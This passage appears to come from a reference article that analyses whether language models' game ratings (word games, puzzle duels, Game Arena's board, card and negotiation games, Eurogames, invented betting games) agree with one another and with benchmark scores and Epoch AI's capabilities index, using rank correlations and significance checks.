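Two groups used word games. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) chose seven games from clembench, a collection of dialogue games that includes Taboo and three versions of Wordle. They tested eight publicly downloadable models with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All eight scored above 70% on an instruction-following test, which should have limited losses from formatting mistakes.

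Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, scored about the same on two large question-and-answer benchmarks but very differently on several of the conversational games. This could mean that conversation requires an ability the benchmarks don't measure, or that one model handled the games' prompts better.

To find out which abilities were involved, Momentè and colleagues added a third kind of test, based on the ones psychologists use for people. They measured agreement between tests with Kendall's τ, another rank correlation. It is the number of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Eight models make 28 pairs, and τ must be at least about 0.64 to be statistically significant.

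Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both the games and the question-and-answer benchmarks. Working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with the games, while planning correlated more strongly with the benchmarks. The planning result fits poorly with the common claim that games test planning, though word games probably require less planning than chess.

The study covered eleven abilities and two kinds of score, so at the 5% level about one of the 22 comparisons should be significant by chance. A significant result for games and an insignificant one for benchmarks also does not show that the two differ, since with eight models a τ of 0.64 is significant and a τ of 0.57 is not. Momentè and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative and warn that the psychological tests may not measure the same abilities in a language model.

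The other group had models play against people. *GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) recorded 2,240 sessions with five models. It predates Google's platform of almost the same name. In Akinator, the model asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify an object the person has in mind. In Bluffing, the model asks up to five questions and then decides whether the person's story is true. In its version of Taboo, the person tries to get the model to say a secret word, and the model has to guess the word without first saying it by accident.

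The researchers compared the win rates with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and with the reasoning section of LiveBench. For Akinator and Bluffing, τ was 0.6 with both, so each benchmark ranked eight of the ten pairs of models in the same order as the win rates did. For Taboo, τ was −0.2 with both. With Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, τ was 0.4 for Akinator and Bluffing and 0.2 for Taboo.

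None of these correlations is statistically significant. With five models, only perfect agreement could have been, since even a τ of 0.8 has a p-value of 0.08.

The Taboo result is still useful because its cause is fairly clear. A model can win at Taboo by refusing to answer, because it then avoids saying the taboo word. Mistral Large 2 won 66% of its Taboo games, 2% of its Akinator games and none of its Bluffing games, where it often failed to commit to a verdict. All five models won between 61% and 67% of their Taboo games, so their order was close to arbitrary.

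Hu, Li and colleagues then rescored the same sessions by replaying each conversation and asking the model, after every turn, to list its best guesses at the secret word. Ranking the models by how soon and how high the right word appeared on the list gave a τ of 0.8 with both GPQA and LiveBench. Five models are too few to prove much, but the change from −0.2 to 0.8 fits the explanation that the game did test reasoning and the win rate did not capture it.

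### Duels between models

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) covers the most models of any study here, and its rating is the closest to the head-to-head ratings Game Arena publishes. Its 18 entrants set puzzles for each other. Sixteen were separate models, and the other two were versions of those models set to reason less.

In each round, one model writes a short computer program that accepts only certain inputs, and must also supply an input that the program accepts. If the supplied input fails, the opponent gets the point. If it works, the opponent sees the program and has to find an accepted input of its own. The proposer gets the point if the opponent fails, and the round is a draw if the opponent succeeds. A duel has 14 rounds, with each model proposing seven times. Each pair of models played six duels, for a total of 918. Henniger and Poesia fitted a Bradley–Terry model to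 the results. The tournament cost about $2,400.

The ratings were compared with published scores on five benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real software, and TextQuests uses old text-adventure games. GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam test expert knowledge.

| Benchmark | Models | Rank correlation with duel rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
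| ARC-AGI-2 | 13 | 0.84 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| GPQA Diamond | 17 | 0.77 | 0.42 to 0.93 |
| TextQuests | 14 | 0.77 | 0.31 to 0.96 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.90 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 0.69 | 0.26 to 0.91 |

All five intervals exclude zero. Henniger and Poesia calculated 15 such correlations, counting separate ratings for proposing and solving, and state that all 15 remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. However, five of the corrected p-values in their table are above 0.05, including those for the overall rating with SWE-Bench Pro (0.057) and Humanity's Last Exam (0.098). All 15 pass a more lenient correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The correlations are very probably real, but their size is uncertain.

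The researchers ran the whole tournament three times, and the three rankings correlated at 0.95, so luck in the duels isn't the main problem.

The ratings correlate about equally well with benchmarks of puzzles, science questions, software repair and text adventures, which again suggests that they reflect general capability more than any single skill. Henniger and Poesia argue that the duels measure reasoning and not just programming, because success at proposing puzzles correlated at 0.90 with ARC-AGI-2 but only 0.57 with SWE-Bench Pro. Success at solving them correlated at 0.80 with both benchmarks. The difference for proposing is suggestive, but with only 14 models, the true correlation behind the 0.57 could easily be anywhere from near zero to about 0.85.

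For someone choosing a model to write software, it matters more whether the duel rating adds information to existing benchmarks. In a rough test using the published scores, averaging each model's ranks on GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and TextQuests gives a ranking that correlates at 0.66 with SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 0.72 for the duel rating. After controlling for that average, the partial correlation between the duel rating and SWE-Bench Pro is 0.43, but with only 14 models the interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.80. The duels may therefore provide some extra information about software work, or none.

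The relation is weakest among the top-rated models, where a buyer would most want it. For the six models with the highest duel ratings, the rank correlation between duel rating and score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, is −0.31. GPT-5.4 won the tournament but ranked fifth of the six on SWE-Bench Pro, so choosing the duel winner would have been a poor way to choose a model for programming. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked third in the duels and first on SWE-Bench Pro. With only six closely matched models, a correlation like this can arise by chance, and the narrow range of ratings would shrink even a strong correlation.

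Some of the mismatches have identifiable causes. GPT-5.5 set to reason less solved 89% of the valid puzzles it faced, the fifth-best rate, but ranked 14th because it supplied wrong answers with 66% of the puzzles it proposed. Checking one's own work is useful in engineering, and question-and-answer benchmarks hardly test it, so the game may measure a skill they mostly miss. The wrong answers may instead show only that the model stopped reasoning too soon. GPT-5.4 finished 300 points ahead of GPT-5.5 at full effort, despite similar scores on most of the benchmarks, and wrote about two and a half times as much text.

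Puzzle-duel scores are also more likely than other game scores to correlate with benchmarks, because solving an opponent's puzzle is much like answering a benchmark question about mathematics or code. The only difference is who wrote the question. A correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 for these duels therefore gives little reason to expect a similar correlation for poker or Werewolf.

### The coefficients side by side

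The table below gives Pearson's coefficient for chess, Kendall's τ for Akinator, Taboo, Bluffing and the clembench games, and Spearman's coefficient for the rest. For the five video games, mathematics refers to AIME 2025, coding to Aider, knowledge to Humanity's Last Exam, and language to LiveBench's language section. The last column gives the coefficient needed for significance at the 5% level in a single comparison.

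| Game | Source | Models | Reasoning or mathematics | Coding | Knowledge | Other | Needed for 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Kolasani and colleagues | 7 settings of at most 4 models | – | 0.69 | – | – | 0.75 |
| Puzzle duels | Henniger and Poesia | 13–17 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.69 and 0.77 | 0.77 (text adventures) | 0.49–0.56 |
| Sokoban | Hu, Huo and colleagues | 8 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.79 (language) | 0.74 |
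| Tetris | Hu, Huo and colleagues | 8 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 (language) | 0.74 |
| 2048 | Hu, Huo and colleagues | 8 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 (language) | 0.74 |
| Candy Crush | Hu, Huo and colleagues | 8 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.67 (language) | 0.74 |
| Ace Attorney | Hu, Huo and colleagues | 8 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.98 (language) | 0.74 |
| Clembench games | Momentè and colleagues | 8 | – | – | – | about 0.64 or more (working memory, emotional intelligence) | 0.64 |
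| Akinator | Hu, Li and colleagues | 5 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.4 (Chatbot Arena) | 1.0 |
| Taboo | Hu, Li and colleagues | 5 | −0.2 | – | −0.2 | 0.2 (Chatbot Arena) | 1.0 |
| Bluffing | Hu, Li and colleagues | 5 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.4 (Chatbot Arena) | 1.0 |

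## Whether ratings agree from one game to the next

Games have more in common with each other than with most work. If a model's chess rating is a poor guide to how it will do at another game, the rating probably reflects skill at chess alone, and it is unlikely to be a good guide to software repair or supply-chain planning.

Games that imitate a particular job are an exception. A bargaining game may well have more in common with a sales negotiation than with checkers, so a model's poor result at checkers would not count against using its bargaining rating to predict how well it negotiates sales. Agreement between games doesn't prove much by itself. Two games can rank models alike because they share a method of measurement, as Campbell and Fiske pointed out.

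### Ten games and one overall rating

The largest body of evidence is the Game Arena study by Plomecka and colleagues, which covers 147,015 matches between 39 models across ten games. The games include Four in a Row, which is Connect Four. In Dots and Boxes, players take turns drawing lines between neighbouring dots, and whoever draws the fourth side of a box scores it and moves again. In Lines of Action, each side tries to join all its pieces into one group. In Bargaining, two players divide books, hats and basketballs without knowing what each item is worth to the other. Word Association works like Codenames, with one player giving a one-word clue and a teammate guessing which words on the board it refers to. In the Coin Game, two teammates collect coins on a shared board without being able to talk. In these last two games, each team is made up of copies of the same model.

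For each game, the table shows the expert raters' average scores (0 to 5) on six demands and the highest-rated model.

| Game | Planning | Tactics | Spatial | Uncertainty | Social | Language | Highest-rated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Checkers | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Four in a Row | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
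| Lines of Action | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Dots and Boxes | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Dark Hex | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Coin Game | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | GPT-5.5 |
| Poker | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Bargaining | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
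| Word Association | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 | Gemini 4 Carbon |

Raters skipped games they didn't know. All fifteen scored chess, checkers and poker, but only three scored Lines of Action and the Coin Game. Agreement among the four who scored Dark Hex was only 0.34.

Everyone who wrote the study works at Google DeepMind or Kaggle, and Google's models lead seven of the ten games and rank first and second overall. Google's models also led at chess in February 2026, when Kelly announced the platform's expansion. A game's rules leave little room to favour anyone in a single match, and the paper includes some very bad results for Google's models. But Google chose the games and how to combine them, and both choices affect who comes first.

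To combine the games, Plomecka and colleagues count each match as a win, a draw or a loss and fit a single Bradley–Terry model to all of them. Each match in a game with N recorded matches has weight 1/N, so every game counts equally. With 29,932 poker matches and 8,838 chess matches, a poker match has about 30% as much weight as a chess match. Not every model played every game. The top three models overall, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, have no poker rating because they arrived after the poker data was last updated.

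This method assumes that each model has one strength that applies in all ten games, so the overall ratings can't show that such a strength exists.

### How much of the order is common to the games

The main evidence for a strength common to the games comes from leaving out one game at a time and refitting the overall ratings. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was between 0.93 and 0.97. With 39 models there are 741 pairs, so between 10 and 26 pairs changed order. The same four models ranked highest whichever game was left out. Six other ways of combining the games gave similar rankings, with τ between 0.92 and 0.95.

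Much of that agreement comes from overlap, because each pair of rankings has nine games in common. Suppose the ten games measured ten unrelated skills and counted equally. The average over nine of them would still correlate with the average over all ten at √0.9, or about 0.95, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.80 if the scores follow a bell curve. The games do have something in common, but a correlation of 0.6 between every pair would be enough to produce a τ of about 0.95, near the middle of the range that Plomecka and colleagues found.

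The rating gaps between models are evidence against a single strength that applies across games. Within a game, two models' ratings differ by 235 points on average, which gives the higher-rated one an expected score of 79%. On the overall scale, they differ by only 92 points on average, which gives an expected score of 63%.

Some of that shrinkage comes from reversals. If a model leads by 300 points at one game and trails by 300 at another, its overall lead is zero. Some comes from averaging expected scores instead of ratings, and would happen without any reversals. A model that leads by 600 points at one game and is level at another has expected scores of 97% and 50%. These average 73%, which corresponds to a lead of 177 points, while the average of the two leads is 300. Comparing 235 with 92 therefore exaggerates how often models swap places, and the rankings are a better guide.

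The overall rating also depends on who plays whom. To save money, the platform's scheduling software stops matching two models at a game once it is clear which is better at it. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and entering it again, using the ratings they had fitted for each game to generate its results. The software gave the returning model mostly opponents of similar strength. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their original overall ratings, although their skill at each game had not changed. If each model had a single strength that applied to every game, the choice of opponents would make little difference.

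### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has an overall rating of 248 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has 222, so Opus 5 should score about 54% against Sol. Opus 5 scored 50% in their 378 matches. The overall ratings look accurate for all the matches combined, but not when the matches are separated by game.

| Game | Opus 5 rating | Sol rating | Expected score for Opus 5 | Actual score | Wins, draws and losses for Opus 5 |
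|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1162 | 878 | 84% | 100% | 4, 0, 0 |
| Lines of Action | 822 | 522 | 85% | 81% | 14, 1, 3 |
| Four in a Row | 678 | 345 | 87% | 80% | 8, 0, 2 |
| Dots and Boxes | 579 | 436 | 69% | 78% | 28, 0, 8 |
| Dark Hex | 315 | 316 | 50% | 63% | 25, 0, 15 |
| Coin Game | 406 | 416 | 49% | 50% | 7, 26, 7 |
| Poker | 375 | 417 | 44% | 41% | 82, 0, 118 |
| Bargaining | 152 | 218 | 41% | 36% | 2, 12, 8 |
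| Chess | 693 | 1134 | 7% | 0% | 0, 0, 8 |

The expected scores, calculated from the ratings for each game, are close to the actual scores. This check is not fully independent because the ratings include these matches, but the matches are a small part of each model's record. The overall ratings predict a nearly even contest at every game, which is badly wrong for five of the nine.

Plomecka and colleagues explain the split with skill profiles. For each model, they multiply its average winning margin at each game by each of the game's six expert scores, then average over the games to get a score for each skill. Opus 5 scores higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and Sol scores higher on uncertainty, social reasoning and language. The results in poker, bargaining and four of the board games fit this explanation.

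Chess doesn't fit, because the experts gave it the highest planning score of all ten games and Sol won all eight matches. The language scores are also doubtful, because Opus 5 has no current rating in Word Association, the only game that depends heavily on language. Its language score comes entirely from games that the experts rated at 1.1 or lower for language.

### Gemini 4 Carbon at Dots and Boxes

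Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first overall by 63 points and has the highest rating at six games, including four board games, but it is last of 39 at Dots and Boxes.

Carbon's overall rating is 338 points above that of GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, which implies that Carbon should win about 87% of their games. Their ratings at Dots and Boxes imply that Carbon should win about 22%. Carbon's rating interval in that game runs from −64 to 47, so it is near the bottom but may not be the worst player.

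Carbon also used far more tokens at this game than any other model, averaging 46,326 a turn. The next highest average was 20,616, and Carbon used 28,764 at Four in a Row and 16,255 at chess. It may have run into a limit on length or time and lost matches without making a valid move. It could also have misread the board or the rule about moving again, and reasoned at length from the mistake. Or it may just play the game badly. Plomecka and colleagues give no reason, and there doesn't seem to be a published explanation elsewhere.

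The match records could settle this by showing how many of Carbon's defeats were instruction-following losses. If most were, the result mainly reflects the harness. That would not be unusual on this platform, where eight models gained 21 to 101 points overall when re-entered under an updated harness. If Carbon made valid moves and was outplayed, then a model can be skilled at chess, checkers and Lines of Action but incompetent at a game that makes similar demands. Neither problem shows in Carbon's skill profile, which is at or near the top on all six dimensions.

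### Chess against Dots and Boxes

The experts' scores for chess and Dots and Boxes differ by less than one point on every demand. If those demands determine how well a model plays, the two games should rank models similarly. Here are the ten models with the highest overall ratings.

| Model | Chess rating | Dots and Boxes rating | Chess rank | Dots and Boxes rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
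| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 81 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1372 | 613 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 907 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 716 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1245 | 488 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1235 | 633 | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1459 | 532 | 2 | 7 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 693 | 579 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 763 | 609 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1315 | 480 | 5 | 9 | 16 |

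The squared differences add up to 206, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 206 / (10 × 99), or −0.25. Carbon accounts for 81 of the 206. The correlation among the other nine models is 0.03, which is close to zero.

The top ten are a misleading sample, though, because a model needs a high average over all the games to be included. A model that is weak at chess can only make the top ten by doing well at other games, as Opus 5 did despite ranking 26th of 39 at chess. Choosing models this way lowers the correlation between any two of the games.

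The correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.42 for nine models spread evenly down the table, from 5th place overall to 37th. For all 39 models it is 0.43, or 0.55 without Carbon. Chance variation in the matches can't explain why the correlation isn't higher, because the intervals in both sets of ratings are narrow compared with the spread between models.

Much of the disagreement between the chess and Dots and Boxes rankings comes from differences between companies. All twelve Claude models rank higher at Dots and Boxes than at chess, with an average position of 16th compared with 28th. None of Google's eight models ranks higher at Dots and Boxes, and their average position is 20th there compared with 6th at chess. Within a company, models rank in a similar order at both games. The rank correlation is 0.95 among the Claude models, 0.80 among OpenAI's fourteen, and 0.75 among Google's,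 excluding Carbon.

A chess rating is therefore useful for guessing which of two Claude models is better at Dots and Boxes, but much less useful for comparing a Claude model with a Gemini model. Ratings may agree within a company only because newer and larger models beat older and smaller ones at most things. The differences between companies presumably come from how they train their models, perhaps including how much chess is in the training data, but the ratings alone can't show that.

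Other pairs of games give the following correlations, with Carbon left out of all of them.

| Games | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row and Dots and Boxes | 38 | 0.84 |
| Chess and Word Association | 36 | 0.77 |
| Chess and Four in a Row | 38 | 0.74 |
| Chess and Dots and Boxes | 38 | 0.55 |
| Chess and poker | 28 | 0.34 |
| Dots and Boxes and poker | 28 | 0.34 |

These are only six of the 45 possible pairs, but they are enough to cast doubt on whether the expert scores predict which games' ratings agree. Chess ratings agree better with those from a word game than with those from Dots and Boxes. This also holds among the 36 models that played all three games, where the figures are 0.77 for the word game and 0.59 for Dots and Boxes.

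Of the games in this table, poker has the lowest correlation with chess, at 0.34, which is not statistically significant (95% interval about −0.04 to 0.63). Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash ranks sixth of 39 models at chess but last of 28 at poker, 187 points behind the next model. The poker data lacks the newest models, which narrows the range of ratings and probably lowers the correlation a little. Across the same 28 models, chess and Dots and Boxes correlate at 0.49.

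### Eurogames and invented games

Zhou and colleagues found in 2025 that the best player changes with the game, as it does in Game Arena. They tested an older set of models, and their result comes from few matches.

Ranking models on some games and then predicting their results in a game not used for the ranking is a stricter test than leaving one game out of an average. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to ten modern strategy board games, including Carcassonne, Splendor and Ark Nova. In these games, players build up resources over many turns and compete for limited opportunities. Twelve combinations of nine models and four harnesses played 480 three-player matches.

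For each of ten games, Zhang and colleagues ranked the entrants by their average results in the other nine. These rankings put 84% of pairs of entrants in the right order for the remaining game, compared with 50% for guessing. The average rank correlation (τ) was 0.66, ranging from 0.49 for Splendor to 0.86 for Carcassonne.

Luck probably accounts for much of the remaining disagreement, because each entrant played a given game only 12 times. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly split each game's 48 matches into two random halves and ranked the entrants on each half. The two rankings agreed at an average τ of only 0.47. At Splendor the figure was 0.18, so nobody could have predicted those results well. Ark Nova had the most repeatable results, at 0.69, but the other nine games predicted its ranking at only 0.60, so that disagreement is more likely to reflect a real difference between the games.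 For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, playing through the company's own Qwen Code harness, was first or second at seven of the ten games but eighth at Ark Nova.

All ten of these games belong to one family, so a model's rating in one should predict its rating in another better than a chess rating predicts a poker rating. The games in the study with the highest agreement also belong to one family. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that invents two-player betting games, somewhat like small versions of poker with extra rules. Because the games are new, a model can't have memorised how to play them. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games, and each match was a single deal.

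Model strengths predicted from the 50 games had a rank correlation of 0.96 with results at ten new ones. Shadarevian and colleagues also used the same software to build six games of other kinds: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. Across ten models, the ranking from the original 50 games had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.88 with each of these games and 0.95 with the six combined.

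The figures are so high partly because the models differ widely in strength. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, lost an average of 2.56 chips a game, while the next weakest model lost 0.55 and the best, GPT-6 Astra, won 0.72, so any reasonable game will separate Llama from the rest. After allowing for luck, Shadarevian and colleagues divided the variation in results into a part due to the model's general strength and a part specific to the model and the game. The specific part was 0.34 times the size of the general part with Llama included, and 0.65 times without it. If these ratios hold for a typical pair of games, the expected correlation is 1/(1 + 0.34), or 0.75, with Llama and 1/(1 + 0.65), or 0.61, without it. The interval for the second ratio is wide, and corresponds to correlations from 0.43 to 0.88.

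Some of the game-specific variation comes from the opponents. One of the invented games uses three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. In theory, a player with the jack should often bluff, because the player with the queen can't tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. GPT-6 Astra worked out this strategy and used it against Llama, which called every time and won six chips per bluff. Astra, the strongest player overall, finished that game 0.95 chips below average. This result could be luck, but it illustrates how a sound strategy can lose to an opponent that never folds.

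The estimate of 0.61 is close to the 0.6 that would account for the stability of Game Arena's overall ranking. With correlations of that size, adding games helps, but only up to a point. If every pair of games correlates at r, the average of k games correlates with a new one at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

If the correlation r between ratings in any two games is 0.6, the average rating from nine games correlates with the rating in a tenth at 0.75. Averaging more games cannot raise this correlation above √0.6, or about 0.77, because the rest of a model's performance at the new game is specific to that game. An overall game rating could predict performance at a job this well only if the job had as much in common with the games as the games have with each other.

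## Tournament ratings compared with general capability scores

The published correlations compare games with one benchmark at a time, and any single benchmark may rank a model unusually high or low. A general capability score combines many benchmarks, so each one's quirks matter less. Comparing such a score with Game Arena's ratings is a fairer test of whether the models that win games are also the most capable at other tasks.

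### How many benchmarks become one number

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average wouldn't work, because nobody has run every model on every benchmark, and a model tested only on the hard ones would look weak. Schools face the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and the index borrows their solution. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

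score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 155 should score 73%, and one at 160 should score 88%. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores match the known scores as closely as possible.

Epoch AI's index uses nearly the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. As with Elo, only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 130 and GPT-5's to 150. It leaves out benchmarks that report Elo-style ratings because the method needs scores between 0 and 1, so Game Arena's ratings are not part of the index.

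The ECI also has weaknesses. A company can train its models for well-known benchmarks, and a model needs only four benchmark results to get a score. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, and some of its researchers helped write the paper, but Epoch owns and runs the index independently.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a rival Intelligence Index, which also combines several benchmarks. It has separate indexes for professions such as law and finance. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the company runs every component benchmark itself and weights each capability by how often the profession uses it. The company's general scores can agree closely with Epoch's. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Claude Fable 5, and Epoch puts them 1.4 points apart.

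### Whether one ability explains the scores

A single score for general capability makes sense only if benchmarks mostly rank models in the same order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch acknowledges that some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones.

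Principal component analysis measures how much the benchmarks have in common. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half of all the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, and the largest weights were similar, as expected if a general ability affected all the scores. Balrog, a benchmark of computer games, had a weight of 0.27, the same as LiveBench's.

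The analysis covered models with at least eight benchmark scores and filled in each missing score with an average from the five most similar models. This probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are, so half may be an overestimate.

The second component, which Epoch called "Claudiness", was barely larger than random data would produce, but it had a recognisable pattern. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to benchmarks of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

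Epoch describes two possible explanations for the large first component. A single underlying ability may determine how well a model does at everything, or the abilities may be separate and companies may work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would be similar in either case. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

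Researchers disagree about how many underlying abilities explain language models' test scores. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, and Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in language models. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's 2023 finding of one general factor with a study from the same year that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number of factors depends on which tests a researcher includes. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied principal component analysis to 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, and points out that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A strong general factor therefore doesn't guarantee that a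 model will be good at something new, such as an unfamiliar board game.

### Where chess puzzles fit

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, released in December 2025, consists of 100 positions, each with a single best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. A program created them by playing the first six moves of each game at random, letting Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength, and picking positions in which the player had missed the best move. Models are unlikely to have memorised such positions. At the time of release, no leading model had solved 40% of the puzzles. Five experienced human players each tried 20 of them, and the best two solved 75%.

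Chess puzzles are not among the 12 benchmarks that make up 80% of the weight in Epoch's general component, or the seven that make up most of the second component. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a near-zero correlation, which also suggests that the puzzles have little to do with the general factor. Epoch thinks chess has little broader significance, but that the puzzles plausibly measure spatial reasoning and planning.

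In October 2026 an outside audit found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budgets on the puzzles without answering, which counted as a failure. The same problem may affect game ratings. Epoch's second version of the puzzles, released that month, prompts a model to continue if its reply is cut short and asks for an immediate move if it runs out of tokens. Overall scores stayed broadly similar.

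### Matching 25 models

The ECI scores that Epoch AI used in an analysis dated 1 September 2026 cover 25 of the 39 Game Arena models. The other 14 are mostly newer and include six of the top seven in Game Arena's overall ranking. The table ranks the 25 models from 1 to 25 on each measure.

| Model | Released | ECI | ECI rank | Overall game rank | Chess rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 161.6 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
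| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 161.1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 Jul 2026 | 158.9 | 3 | 18 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 158.7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 157.1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 156.5 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 Jul 2026 | 156.2 | 8 | 20 | 13 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 Aug 2026 | 156.2 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
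| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 155.9 | 10 | 17 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 Jun 2026 | 155.9 | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.0 | 12 | 15 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 154.6 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 154.4 | 14 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 Jul 2026 | 154.1 | 15 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 Jul 2026 | 153.9 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 153.3 | 17 | 12 | 10 |
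| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 Feb 2026 | 152.2 | 18 | 21 | 23 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 Feb 2026 | 152.1 | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 Dec 2025 | 151.7 | 20 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 Mar 2026 | 149.3 | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 17 Apr 2026 | 149.2 | 22 | 25 | 18 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 23 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 146.9 | 24 | 22 | 25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 Aug 2025 | 145.9 | 25 | 23 | 20 |

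The rank correlation with the ECI is 0.64 for the overall game rating (95% interval 0.32 to 0.82) and 0.34 for the chess rating (−0.07 to 0.65). These coefficients, and the others below that involve game ratings, are this reference's own calculations from the published figures. The difference between the two correlations is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.01 on a test for correlations from the same models). But the 25 models come from only four companies, so they are not independent, which makes the intervals too narrow and the p-value too low.

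This comparison matches models only by name, because Game Arena's rating tables list no reasoning settings and the ECI gives each model one score across all settings. In another table from Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.6 has the same score at its maximum reasoning effort as with no extended reasoning. Two of the names match only loosely, because Epoch lists Grok 4.3 as a beta and Grok 4.20 without the word "Reasoning". Leaving out both models gives 0.58 for the overall rating and 0.28 for chess.

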